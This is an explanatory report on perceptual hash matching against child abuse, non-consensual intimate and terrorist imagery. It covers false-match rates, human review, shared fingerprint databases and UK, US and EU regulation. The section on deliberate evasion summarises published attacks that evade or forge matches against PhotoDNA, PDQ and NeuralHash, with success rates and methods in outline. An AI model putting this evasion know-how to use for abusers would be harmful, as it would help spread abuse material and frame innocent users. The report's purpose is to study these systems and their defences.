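Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide that year and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. It said it had too little data to calculate an error rate. If its matches were as reliable as Google's, about 140 would have been false, or one for every 70 million items processed. This rough estimate combines figures from two companies, which may use different tools. The resulting rate is tens of thousands of times lower than the estimate based on faces, but still hundreds of times higher than one in 50 billion.

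Several things could explain the gap. Most uploads aren't close-up portraits, and the test on pictures without people produced no false matches. CelebA is also unusually uniform, with mostly frontal faces, little background and more than 70 per cent white people. Companies told the Commission that they combine several detection technologies to increase accuracy. Microsoft's undisclosed threshold may also be stricter than either threshold in the study. With only one false pair at the threshold of 150, the estimate of 0.05 per cent could easily be several times too high or too low.

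Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge most of these limits. They asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them test on real material, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper. They know of no independent, rigorous evaluation that confirms the official error rates.

They also note that Meta reported a false positive rate of 0.12 per cent for 2024, which they consider in line with their own estimates. However, their estimates are of the share of innocent images that match, whereas Meta's figure is the share of matches that it later reversed. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) covers unencrypted private messages on Messenger and Instagram that involved at least one user in the EU. Meta took action on about 1.5 million images and videos, users appealed against about 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 0.12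 per cent of the 1.5 million. Without knowing how many innocent files Meta scanned, nobody can convert this into a rate per upload.

Meta's figure is probably too low even as a share of matches. Users appealed against only about 5 per cent of the decisions, and unchallenged errors are unlikely to be counted. Some users may not bother to appeal, and others may not want to discuss such an accusation. In 2023, when users appealed against about 7 per cent of decisions, Meta restored 11,600 of 3.6 million items, or 0.32 per cent. Hash matching still compares well with the rest of Meta's moderation. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91 per cent of its enforcement on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram was correct at the end of the first half of 2026, across all types of content.

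### Review, repeated matches and appeals

Human review is the main protection against false matches. A reviewer who sees a holiday photograph can reject the match in seconds. Reviewing every match keeps most errors from reaching the user, but companies don't always do this. Meta's reviewers audit daily samples of the material its software detects. An alert system also flags large clusters of matches, which can reveal a faulty fingerprint that repeatedly catches the same innocent picture.

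Review is harder for intimate images of adults. Platforms usually hold only the fingerprint of the known image, so a reviewer can't compare the two pictures. If the upload is a nude of a different adult who posted it willingly, the reviewer may see nothing in it to show that the match is false.

A service can also wait for several matches before it acts. Apple's plan for NeuralHash required 30 matching images in an account before anyone at the company could look at them. The Educated Guesswork blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* explains how Apple chose this number. Apple had measured about 3 false matches per 100 million images but assumed one per million to be cautious. It then set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be one in a trillion, even for a photo library larger than any on iCloud.

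Such a rule is very effective if errors are independent. At one false match per million, someone with 100,000 photographs has roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one false match and practically no chance of 30. But photographs in the same library are often alike and have similar codes, so if one falsely matches an abuse image, similar ones may too. The result also depends on Apple's assumed error rate. For unblurred faces and a set of 10 million images, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that NeuralHash would falsely match 0.55 per cent of pictures. At that rate, a library of 10,000 portraits would produce about 55 false matches and cross the threshold. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the one for PhotoDNA, and it is far above the rate Apple measured.

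The rule also lets offenders with small collections go undetected. Someone with 29 known abuse images would never trigger a review. If the system missed 24 per cent of true matches, an account would need about 40 known images, on average, before 30 of them matched. Waiting for multiple matches makes little sense for intimate images because a single upload can do the damage.

Appeals correct errors only after the errors have affected someone. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that an appeal can take a long time, and the user may meanwhile lose access to an account and the personal data in it. Even if the company restores the account, the accusation may have damaged the person's reputation. They cite a father whom Google flagged over photographs of his naked toddler that he had taken for a doctor. The photographs were new, so a classifier probably flagged them, but a false match could have similar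 consequences.

A company may also store the pictures it flags. Meta generally keeps detected material for a year and data about appeals for 195 days.

Few appeals succeed. Google received 216 appeals against account suspensions in the EU in 2024 and reinstated 19 accounts, more than the 10 false matches its reviewers had found. The European Commission says that companies gave too little information about their reasons for it to draw conclusions. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, received 31 complaints and reinstated no accounts. No company reported any court complaints in 2023 or 2024.

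People in the EU can also turn to an independent body, Appeals Centre Europe, which accepts disputes about accounts suspended in the previous six months by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two other platforms (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

### How much to review

In May 2026 Ofcom, the British regulator, decided to recommend hash matching for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Its accompanying *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) tells companies to have people review an "appropriate proportion" of matches but sets no percentage. Under the guidance, companies should base the proportion on documented evidence of how well their system performs and revise it as they learn more about the system's errors.

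The guidance asks companies to weigh three considerations:

- **Confidence in the matches.** A company that sets a loose threshold to catch more copies should review more of them. The same applies if it uses unverified fingerprints, meaning that nobody has confirmed what the original images show.
- **Harm to the person depicted.** Review can delay removal. If a company has good reason to trust its matches, it may review fewer of them so that it can take pictures down faster.
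- **Harm to the person who posted the image.** A mistake can cost someone access to a service, or income from advertising and subscriptions. Companies should consider how quickly they could reverse it.

Removing a matched picture immediately helps the victim, but a wrongly accused user would benefit from a check beforehand. Taking a picture down is easier to reverse than closing an account, so a company could reasonably remove the picture at once and have someone review the match before imposing further penalties.

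Digital Watch's *UK proposes hash-matching rules to combat intimate image abuse in search results* reports that, under Ofcom's proposed measure for large search engines, the first match with an unverified fingerprint would go to review as potentially illegal content. Search engines would also have to remove fingerprints found to be unrelated to intimate image abuse. One review can therefore settle how to treat later copies of the same picture, which greatly reduces the work when an image spreads widely.

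The guidance also covers missed matches, which reviewers can't find by looking only at what the software has flagged. Ofcom expects companies to examine some content the software didn't flag, such as images that users have reported or that turn up in samples. If one of these images should have matched, the company can check whether its threshold is too strict. None of the companies' figures in the European Commission's report include a rate of missed matches. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the new measures in place.

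## Deliberate evasion and forged matches

Perceptual hash functions are good at recognising a picture after compression or resizing, but their designers did not expect them to withstand people who set out to defeat them. As Prokos, Fendley and colleagues point out in *Squint Hard Enough*, PDQ's own specification warns of this. Attackers may have one of three aims:

- **Evasion:** altering a harmful image so that it no longer matches its own fingerprint but still looks the same to a person.
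- **Forged match:** altering an innocent image so that it matches a fingerprint on the list.
- **Inversion:** working out from a fingerprint what the picture shows.

Forging a match is harder than evading one. At PDQ's recommended threshold, an evader has to change any 31 of the code's 256 bits. An innocent picture typically differs from any given code on the list in about 128 bits, so a forger has to make about 98 of those bits match.

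Forged matches could harm innocent people. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, warn that attackers could frame users with harmless-looking pictures or overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Prokos and colleagues also describe the reverse attack, in which someone alters an abuse image to have nearly the same code as a legitimate picture, then gets the altered image onto the list. The system would then flag anyone who shared the legitimate picture.

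The difficulty also depends on how much access the attacker has to the algorithm. An attacker with white-box access knows the algorithm and can calculate how a change to the picture will affect the code. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit pictures and look at the results. Outsiders can study how PDQ and NeuralHash work, but until 2026 no one had published a full mathematical description of PhotoDNA.

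### Success rates in published attacks

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, tested evasion against PDQ, two versions of pHash and two simpler functions. Their simulated attacker did not know how the functions worked but could compute as many hashes as necessary. In 10,000 attempts on each function, the attack failed only once, a success rate above 99.9 per cent. Most of the altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, although evading PDQ required more visible changes.

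A service could respond by loosening its threshold, but it would then flag many more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated the effect of checking the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017 against a list of 100,000 fingerprints. PDQ would wrongly flag about 1 million images a day at a threshold of 70 bits, 130 million at 85 and 1.6 billion at 90. Their attack could still evade detection at all three thresholds. The paper's often-quoted figure of more than a billion false matches a day applies only to the loosest thresholds, and only to three of the five functions. All three PDQ thresholds are far above the recommended 30, at which false matches would be much rarer and evasion easier.

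The mathematics of one version of pHash shows why a looser threshold helps so little. This version keeps its wave measurements as ordinary numbers and doesn't reduce them to bits. If δ is the list of changes to the pixels of the shrunken picture and A is the wave transform, then:

distance between the two codes = ‖Aδ‖ ≤ ‖δ‖

The bars stand for Euclidean length, so the code can't change by more than the picture does. To cross a threshold T, an attacker must therefore change the picture by at least T. The loosest threshold tested, T = 1.6, would wrongly flag some 660 million images a day. Even at that threshold, the minimum change over 32 × 32 pixels averages only 0.05 per pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white.

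Struppek and colleagues, who had full knowledge of NeuralHash, altered 10,000 photographs, trying to give each exactly the same code as one of 20,580 dog pictures, which stood in for a list of abuse images. They succeeded with 90.8 per cent of the photographs. Many of the forgeries had patches of colour that were hardly noticeable, though some were conspicuous.

Prokos and colleagues forged matches without using the inner workings of the hash functions. They succeeded against PhotoDNA with 17 of 30 pairs of pictures in their main test and 27 in their best variation, and against PDQ with all 30. The attacks took three to four hours. They also altered pictures to evade PhotoDNA in less than an hour.

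In *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion, that PDQ, NeuralHash and PhotoDNA all show "notable robustness". They tested black-box attacks on 100 images, with no more than 5,000 queries per image and a limit on how much the image could change. No attempt to forge a match succeeded. The best evasion attack worked on 1 per cent of images for PDQ and 28 per cent for NeuralHash, but 92 per cent for PhotoDNA.

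Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, published the first mathematical description of a function that produced the same codes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. It let them evade PhotoDNA and forge matches, including exact ones, with success rates at or near 100 per cent. The attacks ran in seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. According to the security news site CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of them work on the version now in use.

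### Why the results differ

The table compares the black-box studies. The query counts for the earlier work are those that Madden and colleagues give.

| Attack | Earlier studies, many queries | Madden and colleagues, up to 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Evading PDQ | Over 99.9% (Jain and colleagues, up to 8 million queries) | At most 1% |
| Evading PhotoDNA | Shown on sample images (Prokos and colleagues) | Up to 92% |
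| Forging a PhotoDNA match | 57% to 90% (Prokos and colleagues, about 2 million queries) | 0% |
| Forging a PDQ match | 100% (Prokos and colleagues, about 600,000 queries) | 0% |

The most obvious difference is the number of queries. A limit is realistic when the attacker has to go through a company's server, where the company could notice someone submitting hundreds of thousands of versions of one picture. But a person with PDQ's published code or a leaked copy of PhotoDNA can compute hashes at home without anyone noticing. Madden and colleagues also ran the functions on their own computers, and say slow programs limited how many queries they could make.

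The studies also define a successful evasion differently. Madden and colleagues counted an evasion only if at least 30 per cent of the bits changed, which is 77 bits for PDQ. A service using the recommended threshold would miss a picture once 31 bits had changed. The test therefore counts some evasions as failed even though they would have worked in practice, which makes PDQ look more resistant to evasion than it is.

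Their definition of a forged match is more realistic. It required the two codes to differ in less than 10 per cent of their bits, or about 25 bits for PDQ. Prokos and colleagues accepted a difference of up to 90 bits, having found no accidental matches below that level among 157 test pictures. Many of their PDQ forgeries would therefore fail at a threshold of 30 bits. Running the attack for longer could produce an exact match, but only with significant visual noise.

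Evasion of PhotoDNA succeeded under all these assumptions, including the strictest limit on queries. The evidence for convincing forgeries against PDQ at a realistic threshold is much weaker. Work by Deryck and colleagues makes the argument about queries largely irrelevant for PhotoDNA, because an attacker can now work from a mathematical description of the algorithm.

### Recovering a picture from its fingerprint

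Victims who ask platforms to block an intimate image often share only its fingerprint, on the understanding that nobody can reconstruct the image from it. Royal Holloway's *Research reveals image-based sexual abuse removal tools are vulnerable to Generative AI* (2024) reports that researchers found major privacy risks in tools that work this way.

Madden and colleagues trained a program on pairs of images and codes to try to reconstruct pictures from their codes. The program failed on a varied set of photographs. It had some success with handwritten digits and celebrity faces, but only from PhotoDNA's long codes, and the people were not recognisable from the reconstructed faces. Madden and colleagues attribute even this success to the pictures within each of those two sets being similar, since the program could produce a typical digit or face.

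Deryck and colleagues recovered the rough shapes in a picture from its PhotoDNA code, which contradicts the claim that PhotoDNA is irreversible. They used the mathematics of the function, so their result suggests that the code itself contains this information. Steinebach had considered that uncertain for reconstructions by trained programs.

Short codes can also reveal something about a picture. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Struppek and colleagues could use NeuralHash codes to guess what kind of thing a picture showed, succeeding up to 52 per cent of the time in some categories. None of these experiments identified a person from a code alone. Rough shapes that revealed a pose or a scene could still distress a victim, which is a reason to keep lists of fingerprints confidential even though they contain no pictures.

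### Defences

Matching on a company's own servers hides the list and the threshold from attackers. It also makes forged matches less dangerous, because a reviewer can see that the flagged picture is harmless. Scanning on users' devices gives up some of this protection.

Keeping the hash function secret on a server doesn't prevent evasion. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), a paper on the risks of scanning on users' devices, cites experiments by Hao and colleagues in which evasion worked against a server that allowed only limited queries. An attacker who already has a known image and a copy of the hash function can also test whether altered versions still match before uploading anything.

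A service can use several hash functions together. If it acts when any of them matches, an evader has to defeat them all, but the false matches from each function add up. If it acts only when they all match, a match is harder to forge but easier to evade. *Bugs in our Pockets* notes that an alteration that confuses one function is likely to confuse many others, so adding functions may help less against evasion than their number suggests.

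Platforms could also store altered versions of each known image. Jain and colleagues tested this by attacking each of 100 images 50 times. The fingerprints of the altered versions differed from one another by roughly the matching threshold, so storing some of them would not reliably catch the next. A longer list also produces more false matches. With PDQ at a threshold of 70, increasing the list from 100,000 to 500,000 fingerprints raised the share of innocent images flagged from about 0.02 to 0.11 per cent. Adding an altered version that is already circulating is more useful, because it lets platforms catch other copies of it.

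Requiring several matches before acting on an account, as Apple planned, offers little protection against someone who alters every image. In a simulation by Jain and colleagues, users who sent 100 altered illegal images among 1,000 were about as likely to reach the required number of matches as users who sent none.

Madden and colleagues propose flipping some of a code's bits at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from queries. Flipping a tenth of the bits reduced the success rate of the best evasion attack on PhotoDNA from 92 to 27 per cent. For PDQ, however, the same change would put an unaltered copy about 26 bits away from its stored code, close to the recommended limit of 30 for a match.

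The most ambitious defence is a hash function with mathematically proven resistance. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *CERTPHASH*, trained a neural network to imitate existing hash functions while limiting how far its codes can move. For a picture x, a hash function f and a threshold T, they try to prove that:

distance between f(x) and f(x + δ) ≤ T, for every change δ that alters no pixel value by more than ε

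They proved this for all 10,000 photographs in their test, with ε set at 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the range from black to white. For a network with more conventional training against attacks, they could prove it for only 0.01 per cent of the photographs. A version of CertPHash with a weaker guarantee also recognised pictures after ordinary edits better than PhotoDNA, PDQ or NeuralHash did.

CertPHash's guarantee covers only small changes to pixel values, so it doesn't apply to heavy cropping or a large logo. The photographs tested measured 64 by 64 pixels. Protection against forged matches is much less certain. Yang and colleagues proved that about 95 per cent of handwritten digits were safe from forged matches, but the proof required too much computation for the larger network they used on photographs. When they attacked that network with larger changes than the guarantee covers, they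 forged matches for about 19 per cent of photographs, compared with 90 per cent for an unprotected network. Evasion succeeded in only about 1 per cent of cases. Adopting CertPHash would also mean recomputing every fingerprint on the list.

### Evasion in practice

Laboratory success rates show what a determined person could do, but none of these studies measures how many people who share abuse images try to evade matching. Platforms would struggle to find out, because the system handles an altered picture that gets past the check like any other upload. After the Christchurch attack, about 300,000 of the copies that Facebook removed in the first day had got past its checks at upload, but it is unclear how many people had altered the video to avoid detection.

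There is even less evidence about forged matches. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter to EU institutions that had 594 signatories on 1 December, argues against scanning private messages. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel are among its organisers or signatories. The letter warns that targeted attacks could lead to false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users, but it does not explain that figure or describe a case in which someone has forged a match against a real user. The laboratory results make such an attack plausible, particularly against PhotoDNA, but are little guide to how often it would happen.

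Matching still catches a great deal because many people share files as they received them, apart from any compression or resizing by an app. Steinebach left attacks out of his PhotoDNA tests because he wanted to measure performance in normal use, which he assumed would mostly mean checking large amounts of data on hard drives, messengers and social networks. NCMEC's reports of people putting abuse files through AI tools also suggest that many offenders take few precautions, since the tools' operators could report them.

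Evasion also takes continued effort. If one member of a group alters a picture but another uploads the original, the original will still match. The altered version will match too once someone has reported it and a hotline has added its fingerprint to the list. Offenders careful enough to alter every file may prefer to avoid scanned services, as the forum members whom the IWF observes do. Someone who generates a new picture doesn't need to disguise it from hash matching, so these attacks matter most for old photographs and for fakes already on a list.

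## Shared fingerprint databases and the duty to use them

A platform that has an abuse image's fingerprint can block further copies on its own service, but the person who posted it can try another. Shared databases let companies share fingerprints, so other services can block images that have never been posted there. These databases differ mainly in who decides which fingerprints are added.

### Lists that analysts check

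Suppose someone reports a web page with an abuse photograph to the IWF. An analyst decides whether the photograph is illegal under UK law and records how severe it is. If it is illegal, the IWF computes its fingerprints and adds them to a list it supplies to member companies. The companies receive only the fingerprints. When a user uploads a copy, the match gives the company grounds to block the picture, close the account and report the user.

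NCMEC gets much of its material from companies. US law requires companies to report apparent CSAM they find on their services, but not to search for it. If a report contains an image that isn't on any list, NCMEC's staff can assess it and share its fingerprint, so the next company to receive the image will recognise it. An AI-generated image can enter either list the same way once an analyst has judged it illegal.

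### Lists that the people shown create

NCMEC's Take It Down service covers sexual images of people under 18. StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs alongside the Revenge Porn Helpline, does the same for adults. With both services, the person shown selects the picture on their own phone or computer, which computes the fingerprint and sends only that. Participating platforms download the fingerprint and compare it with what their users post, so a woman whose former partner threatens to publish a private photograph can have it blocked before he tries to post it.

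StopNCII asks the person reporting a picture whether they appear in it and whether it shows nudity or a sexual act. Nobody checks the answers, because nobody else sees the picture.

StopNCII also accepts deepfakes, but the person shown needs a copy of the file to fingerprint, so someone who has only heard that a fake exists cannot submit it. In 2025 StopNCII was testing a way for platforms and trusted charities to add fingerprints of images they had confirmed as abusive themselves, which would help in such cases.

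Between the launch of StopNCII in December 2021 and August 2025, people opened about 743,000 cases and created 1.85 million fingerprints. By the service's own count, the 15 or so participating platforms had confirmed 37,772 matches, or about one for every 49 fingerprints. Microsoft's figure is much larger, at 268,899 images acted on in Bing's search results by August 2024. The totals evidently measure different things. Microsoft may have counted every search result it suppressed, whereas StopNCII counts confirmed images that platforms blocked.

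### The terrorism database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. If a member finds a video filmed by an attacker and judges that it meets GIFCT's criteria, the member adds the video's fingerprint to the shared database, with labels describing the content. Other members that find a match apply their own rules, so one company may delete a clip that another leaves up as part of a news report.

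GIFCT also has a procedure for sharing information quickly during an attack. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that the procedure was activated 14 times that year and that seven members joined, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The summary gives no totals for fingerprints or matches.

### Lantern

Fingerprints identify files, but the people who share those files often use several services. In 2023 the Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched Lantern, which lets companies exchange "signals" about suspected child exploitation. A signal can be a link, a username, a keyword, an AI prompt or a fingerprint.

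The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes how the streaming service Twitch shared signals about an account it had reported to NCMEC. The signals led Meta to the Facebook account of a man who appeared to be coercing boys into making sexual images. He was the head coach of a children's football academy, and British police later arrested him. In another case, signals from Meta helped the payments company Block find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales of CSAM.

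Members shared about 984,000 signals in 2025. Links made up 58 per cent, fingerprints 38 per cent and account details less than 1 per cent. A company that receives a signal has to investigate for itself and can act only if it finds a breach of its own rules.

By the end of 2025, members had shared more than 2 million signals and reported about 354,000 enforcement actions against accounts, links and content. The enforcement totals exclude actions already taken by the company that sent the signal, so they come closer than most match counts to measuring the effect of sharing. They are incomplete because reporting is voluntary.

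Only about 77,000 of the actions date from 2025, compared with about 277,000 from 2023 and 2024 combined, although the number of signals rose. The Tech Coalition warns that year-to-year changes reflect how companies track their results. It also wants members to send more recent signals, since some describe activity that the receiving company has already dealt with. The split between links and content is uncertain because the Tech Coalition's *2025 Transparency report* reverses the two figures for 2025.

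Signals related to AI rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025. All were links, most commonly to nudify services. A fingerprint list can block only pictures that such a service has already made, but sharing a link to the service can help companies stop people from finding it.

| | NCMEC and IWF lists | Take It Down and StopNCII | GIFCT | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the item | The public, analysts and companies | The person shown | A member company | A member company |
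| Who checks it before sharing | Analysts | Nobody | The company that adds it | The company that shares it |
| What members receive | Fingerprints | Fingerprints | Fingerprints with labels | Mostly links and fingerprints |
| Size | NCMEC: 12.1 million | StopNCII: 1.85 million (August 2025) | No total in its 2025 summary | 2 million signals since launch |
| Recipients | NCMEC: 78 companies | StopNCII: about 15 platforms (2025) | Member companies | 31 companies |
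| What a match leads to | Blocking and a report | Review or removal | A decision under the company's own rules | An investigation |

### Matches and spread

A match shows that a copy of a listed file reached a service that checks for it. The number of matches can rise because the list has grown, the software has improved or more people are sharing the material, and it would be zero if the list deterred everyone from sharing.

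StopNCII's ratio of one match to 49 fingerprints is hard to interpret. Many people register pictures as a precaution, and perhaps most of those pictures were never posted. Others may have been posted on services that don't use the list, or in versions too heavily edited to match.

The benefit of blocking is clearest on the service that does it. When Facebook stopped copies of the Christchurch video at upload, nobody could watch those copies there. The effect on total viewership depends on how many uploaders turned to other services, which Facebook couldn't see.

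A high share of the files that companies send NCMEC are repeats. This can be read as a success for matching, which evidently catches a great deal of old material, or as a failure, because old material still circulates in huge quantities many years after companies began sharing fingerprints.

British enforcement has produced some direct evidence of displacement. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* reports that two file-sharing services under investigation redirected their users to a third, Pixeldrain, which had not taken adequate measures against CSAM. Pixeldrain began using perceptual hash matching after Ofcom approached it. According to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations*, two other file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, also adopted hash matching under pressure from the regulator. Each new adopter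 leaves users fewer services to move to, but neither account reports how much CSAM these services held before and after.

Ofcom's May 2026 *Statement* cites evidence that hash matching is effective at detecting intimate images shared without consent, and predicts that wider use will make them materially less common.

A better test would count the copies that get through. The Counter Extremism Project did this in 2018 when it searched YouTube for known Islamic State videos. Researchers could repeat the count before and after a service joins a shared list, and compare the results with those from similar services that did not join.

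The EU provided a possible natural experiment in 2026, when the legal basis for scanning private messages lapsed from April to July. The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, claimed in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* that as many as 55,000 reports of child abuse went missing every day. That rate would be about 20 million a year. Companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million files from around the world in 2025, and one report can contain several files, so 55,000 a day looks more like a global figure than a European one. Even an accurate count of missing reports would show only how much detection had fallen, not whether people had shared more abuse material.

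### Errors, secrecy and disputed definitions

A mistake on a shared list affects every service that uses it. An analyst may take a young-looking adult for a child, or a company may label news footage as propaganda. If anyone can add to the list, someone may also submit a harmless picture on purpose. In *OFCOM FILE SCANNING*, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2025) objected to the intimate-image database, arguing that its lack of verification created a high risk of abuse.

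Supporters of StopNCII reply that participating platforms had reported no malicious use by late 2025. Checking every image would also require people to send their most private pictures to a stranger, and many would probably give up.

Under the British regulator Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), the platform itself should review the first match with an unverified fingerprint. It should review again if it changes its matching threshold, since a looser threshold may bring in pictures that the first review didn't cover.

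If the reviewer finds that the picture is harmless, the fingerprint may still be correct, because perceptual hashes sometimes match different pictures. Ofcom therefore lets the platform use an uploaded picture to conclude that a fingerprint is wrong only if it reasonably believes that the picture's own fingerprint is identical to the one in the database. The platform should then try to have the fingerprint removed from the database, which corrects the error for everyone who uses it.

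This check would stop someone from suppressing a photograph of a politician at dinner. It is much weaker against someone who fingerprints an adult performer's lawful pictures. The reviewer would see the kind of image the list is meant to contain, so the performer would have to appeal.

Only the company that uploaded a signal to Lantern can delete it, so a member that spots another's mistake has to report it and wait. Companies removed about 44,000 signals in 2025, including almost 25,000 fingerprints. Some were routine deletions under Lantern's retention rules, so the total is a poor measure of how many signals were wrong.

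Secrecy makes errors harder to find. The public can't inspect the images behind a CSAM list, since possessing them is a crime, and publishing the fingerprints would let offenders test altered pictures against them. A government could in theory add a political image without users knowing. Independent audits can reduce this risk, as can a rule that at least two organisations in different countries must have listed an image. The Tech Coalition paid the consultancy BSR to assess Lantern's effects on human rights, but such a review covers procedures and safeguards and can't show that each entry is correct.

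Countries broadly agree on what CSAM is, but no definition of terrorism has the same support. GIFCT began with organisations on a United Nations sanctions list, which consists largely of Islamist groups and would not have covered the Christchurch gunman. It later added footage filmed by attackers, and then their manifestos. Context also matters because a propaganda video and a documentary that quotes it may contain the same frames. GIFCT responds by letting each member decide what to remove. This limits the damage from a bad entry, but a video banned on one service may stay up on another.

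Each of these lists works only on services that use it, and joining doesn't guarantee active participation. Only 15 of Lantern's 31 members shared signals in 2025, up from 8 the year before. The engineering effort is modest for a sizeable company. The chief executive of OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content, told a British parliamentary committee that the first phase of connecting to StopNCII took about 80 hours. The services that attract the most abuse may have the least interest in joining, and persuasion is unlikely to change that.

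### Encrypted messages and scanning on the device

Since a company can't inspect end-to-end encrypted messages on its servers, any comparison with a list would have to happen on the sender's phone before encryption or on the recipient's after decryption. Critics usually call this client-side scanning. IWF's *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse Imagery in E2EE Environments* uses the term "upload prevention" and presents it as a way to stop abuse images from spreading while protecting privacy.

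One argument for requiring companies to use shared databases is that much abuse material would otherwise go undetected. Companies' voluntary searches have produced up to 99 per cent of reports of child abuse material, according to the EPP Group, and those searches end wherever a company introduces encryption. Matching also reveals very little about ordinary users. The victim in an old photograph has a strong claim to have it blocked in private messages as well as in public posts.

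Opponents object to running the scanner on users' devices. *Bugs in our Pockets* argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's phones. A new list would be enough to repurpose the software, and attackers would gain a copy of the hash function. An offender who knows that one app scans can also install another.

The seriousness of these objections depends partly on what happens after a match. If the phone only blocks the picture, a false match is a nuisance that no company or police force learns about. But a real offender also goes unreported and can keep trying with altered versions. If the phone reports the match, investigators gain a lead, but innocent users risk being accused.

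Apple's plan of August 2021 is the most detailed attempt to answer the critics. It covered only photographs being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and not messages. Each phone would have stored the list of fingerprints in a form that its owner couldn't read and produced an encrypted record of each comparison. Apple could have opened these records only once the account reached 30 matches. An employee would then have looked at low-resolution copies of the photographs before Apple reported anyone to NCMEC. Apple also promised to use only fingerprints that at least two child-safety organisations in different jurisdictions had supplied.

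These safeguards dealt fairly well with accidental errors and with the danger of a single government corrupting the list. They couldn't prevent a future law from ordering Apple to search for other things, or to search photographs that users did not intend to upload. Within weeks, outsiders were producing different pictures with the same NeuralHash code. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, when it also announced optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud photographs.

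Apple has a narrower feature called Communication Safety. A reader's comment in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, points out that this feature is meant to prevent children from sending and receiving nude pictures, whereas the scanning proposals are meant to catch adults who share CSAM. Communication Safety recognises nudity without a list, so it can respond to a picture that nobody has seen before. Matching against a fingerprint list can't do that, whether it runs on a phone or a server.

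### What British law expects

Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act recommend specific measures. The UK government's *EM to Draft Amendments Illegal Content Codes* explains that following the code counts as compliance, but a company may choose other measures if it can show that they meet its legal duties equally well. Hash matching is therefore not strictly compulsory. Fines for breaking the underlying duties can reach 10 per cent of worldwide revenue.

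Ofcom's measure on intimate images, announced in May 2026, took effect on 30 September. It covers services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they are mainly pornographic, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It also covers large services at medium risk. Covered services should check existing content within a reasonable time, and new posts before users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards. At least every six months, they should review whether their settings balance false and missed matches appropriately.

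The measure has two significant gaps. It applies only to content that users communicate publicly, so it doesn't cover pictures sent in private messages. Ofcom also accepts cryptographic matching for video when the database doesn't support perceptual matching, and cryptographic matching finds only exact copies.

Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) concentrates on pornography sites and instant messaging. By 26 October, the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name. Several services were connecting to StopNCII, while several others had blocked UK visitors instead. Blocking removes a service from Ofcom's immediate concern, but people outside the UK can still see a British woman's picture on the site.

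Ofcom already recommended hash matching for CSAM on some services. Its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November extends that recommendation to more services and makes clear that pornography services with user uploads should use it. The *Statement* also recommends hash matching for terrorist content and banning users who generate, share or upload child abuse content. It includes a measure on finding previously unidentified CSAM.

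These rules are not yet in force. Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom can issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later, in January 2027 at the earliest.

Ofcom has a separate power to issue a Technology Notice, which can require a particular service to deal with terrorist or child abuse content. For child abuse content, a notice can also cover private messages. When Ofcom (2026) reported to Parliament on this power in February, it was still preparing its advice on how accurate the technology would have to be.

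### Removal within 48 hours in the United States

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is separate from NCMEC's service of the same name, a platform's duty to act begins when the person shown in an intimate image, real or AI-generated, complains. The platform must then remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

The Act sets a firm deadline but does not require platforms to join a shared database or check new uploads against one. The person shown has to find the image and complain separately to each platform that carries it. It is also arguable whether the word "identical" covers cropped or captioned versions, which a perceptual hash could find.

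The two approaches work well together, since a successful complaint can supply the fingerprint that blocks the next upload. Britain is moving towards both. In September Ofcom said it would consult by the end of 2026 on changes to its codes to reflect a British 48-hour rule.

### The European dispute over private messages

EU negotiators are still arguing about what companies may do voluntarily. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so companies need an exemption to scan them for CSAM. The previous exemption expired on 3 April 2026. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the replacement runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, following amendments the European Parliament adopted on 9 July. The Council, which represents the member states, completed the adoption of the new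 exemption on 23 July.

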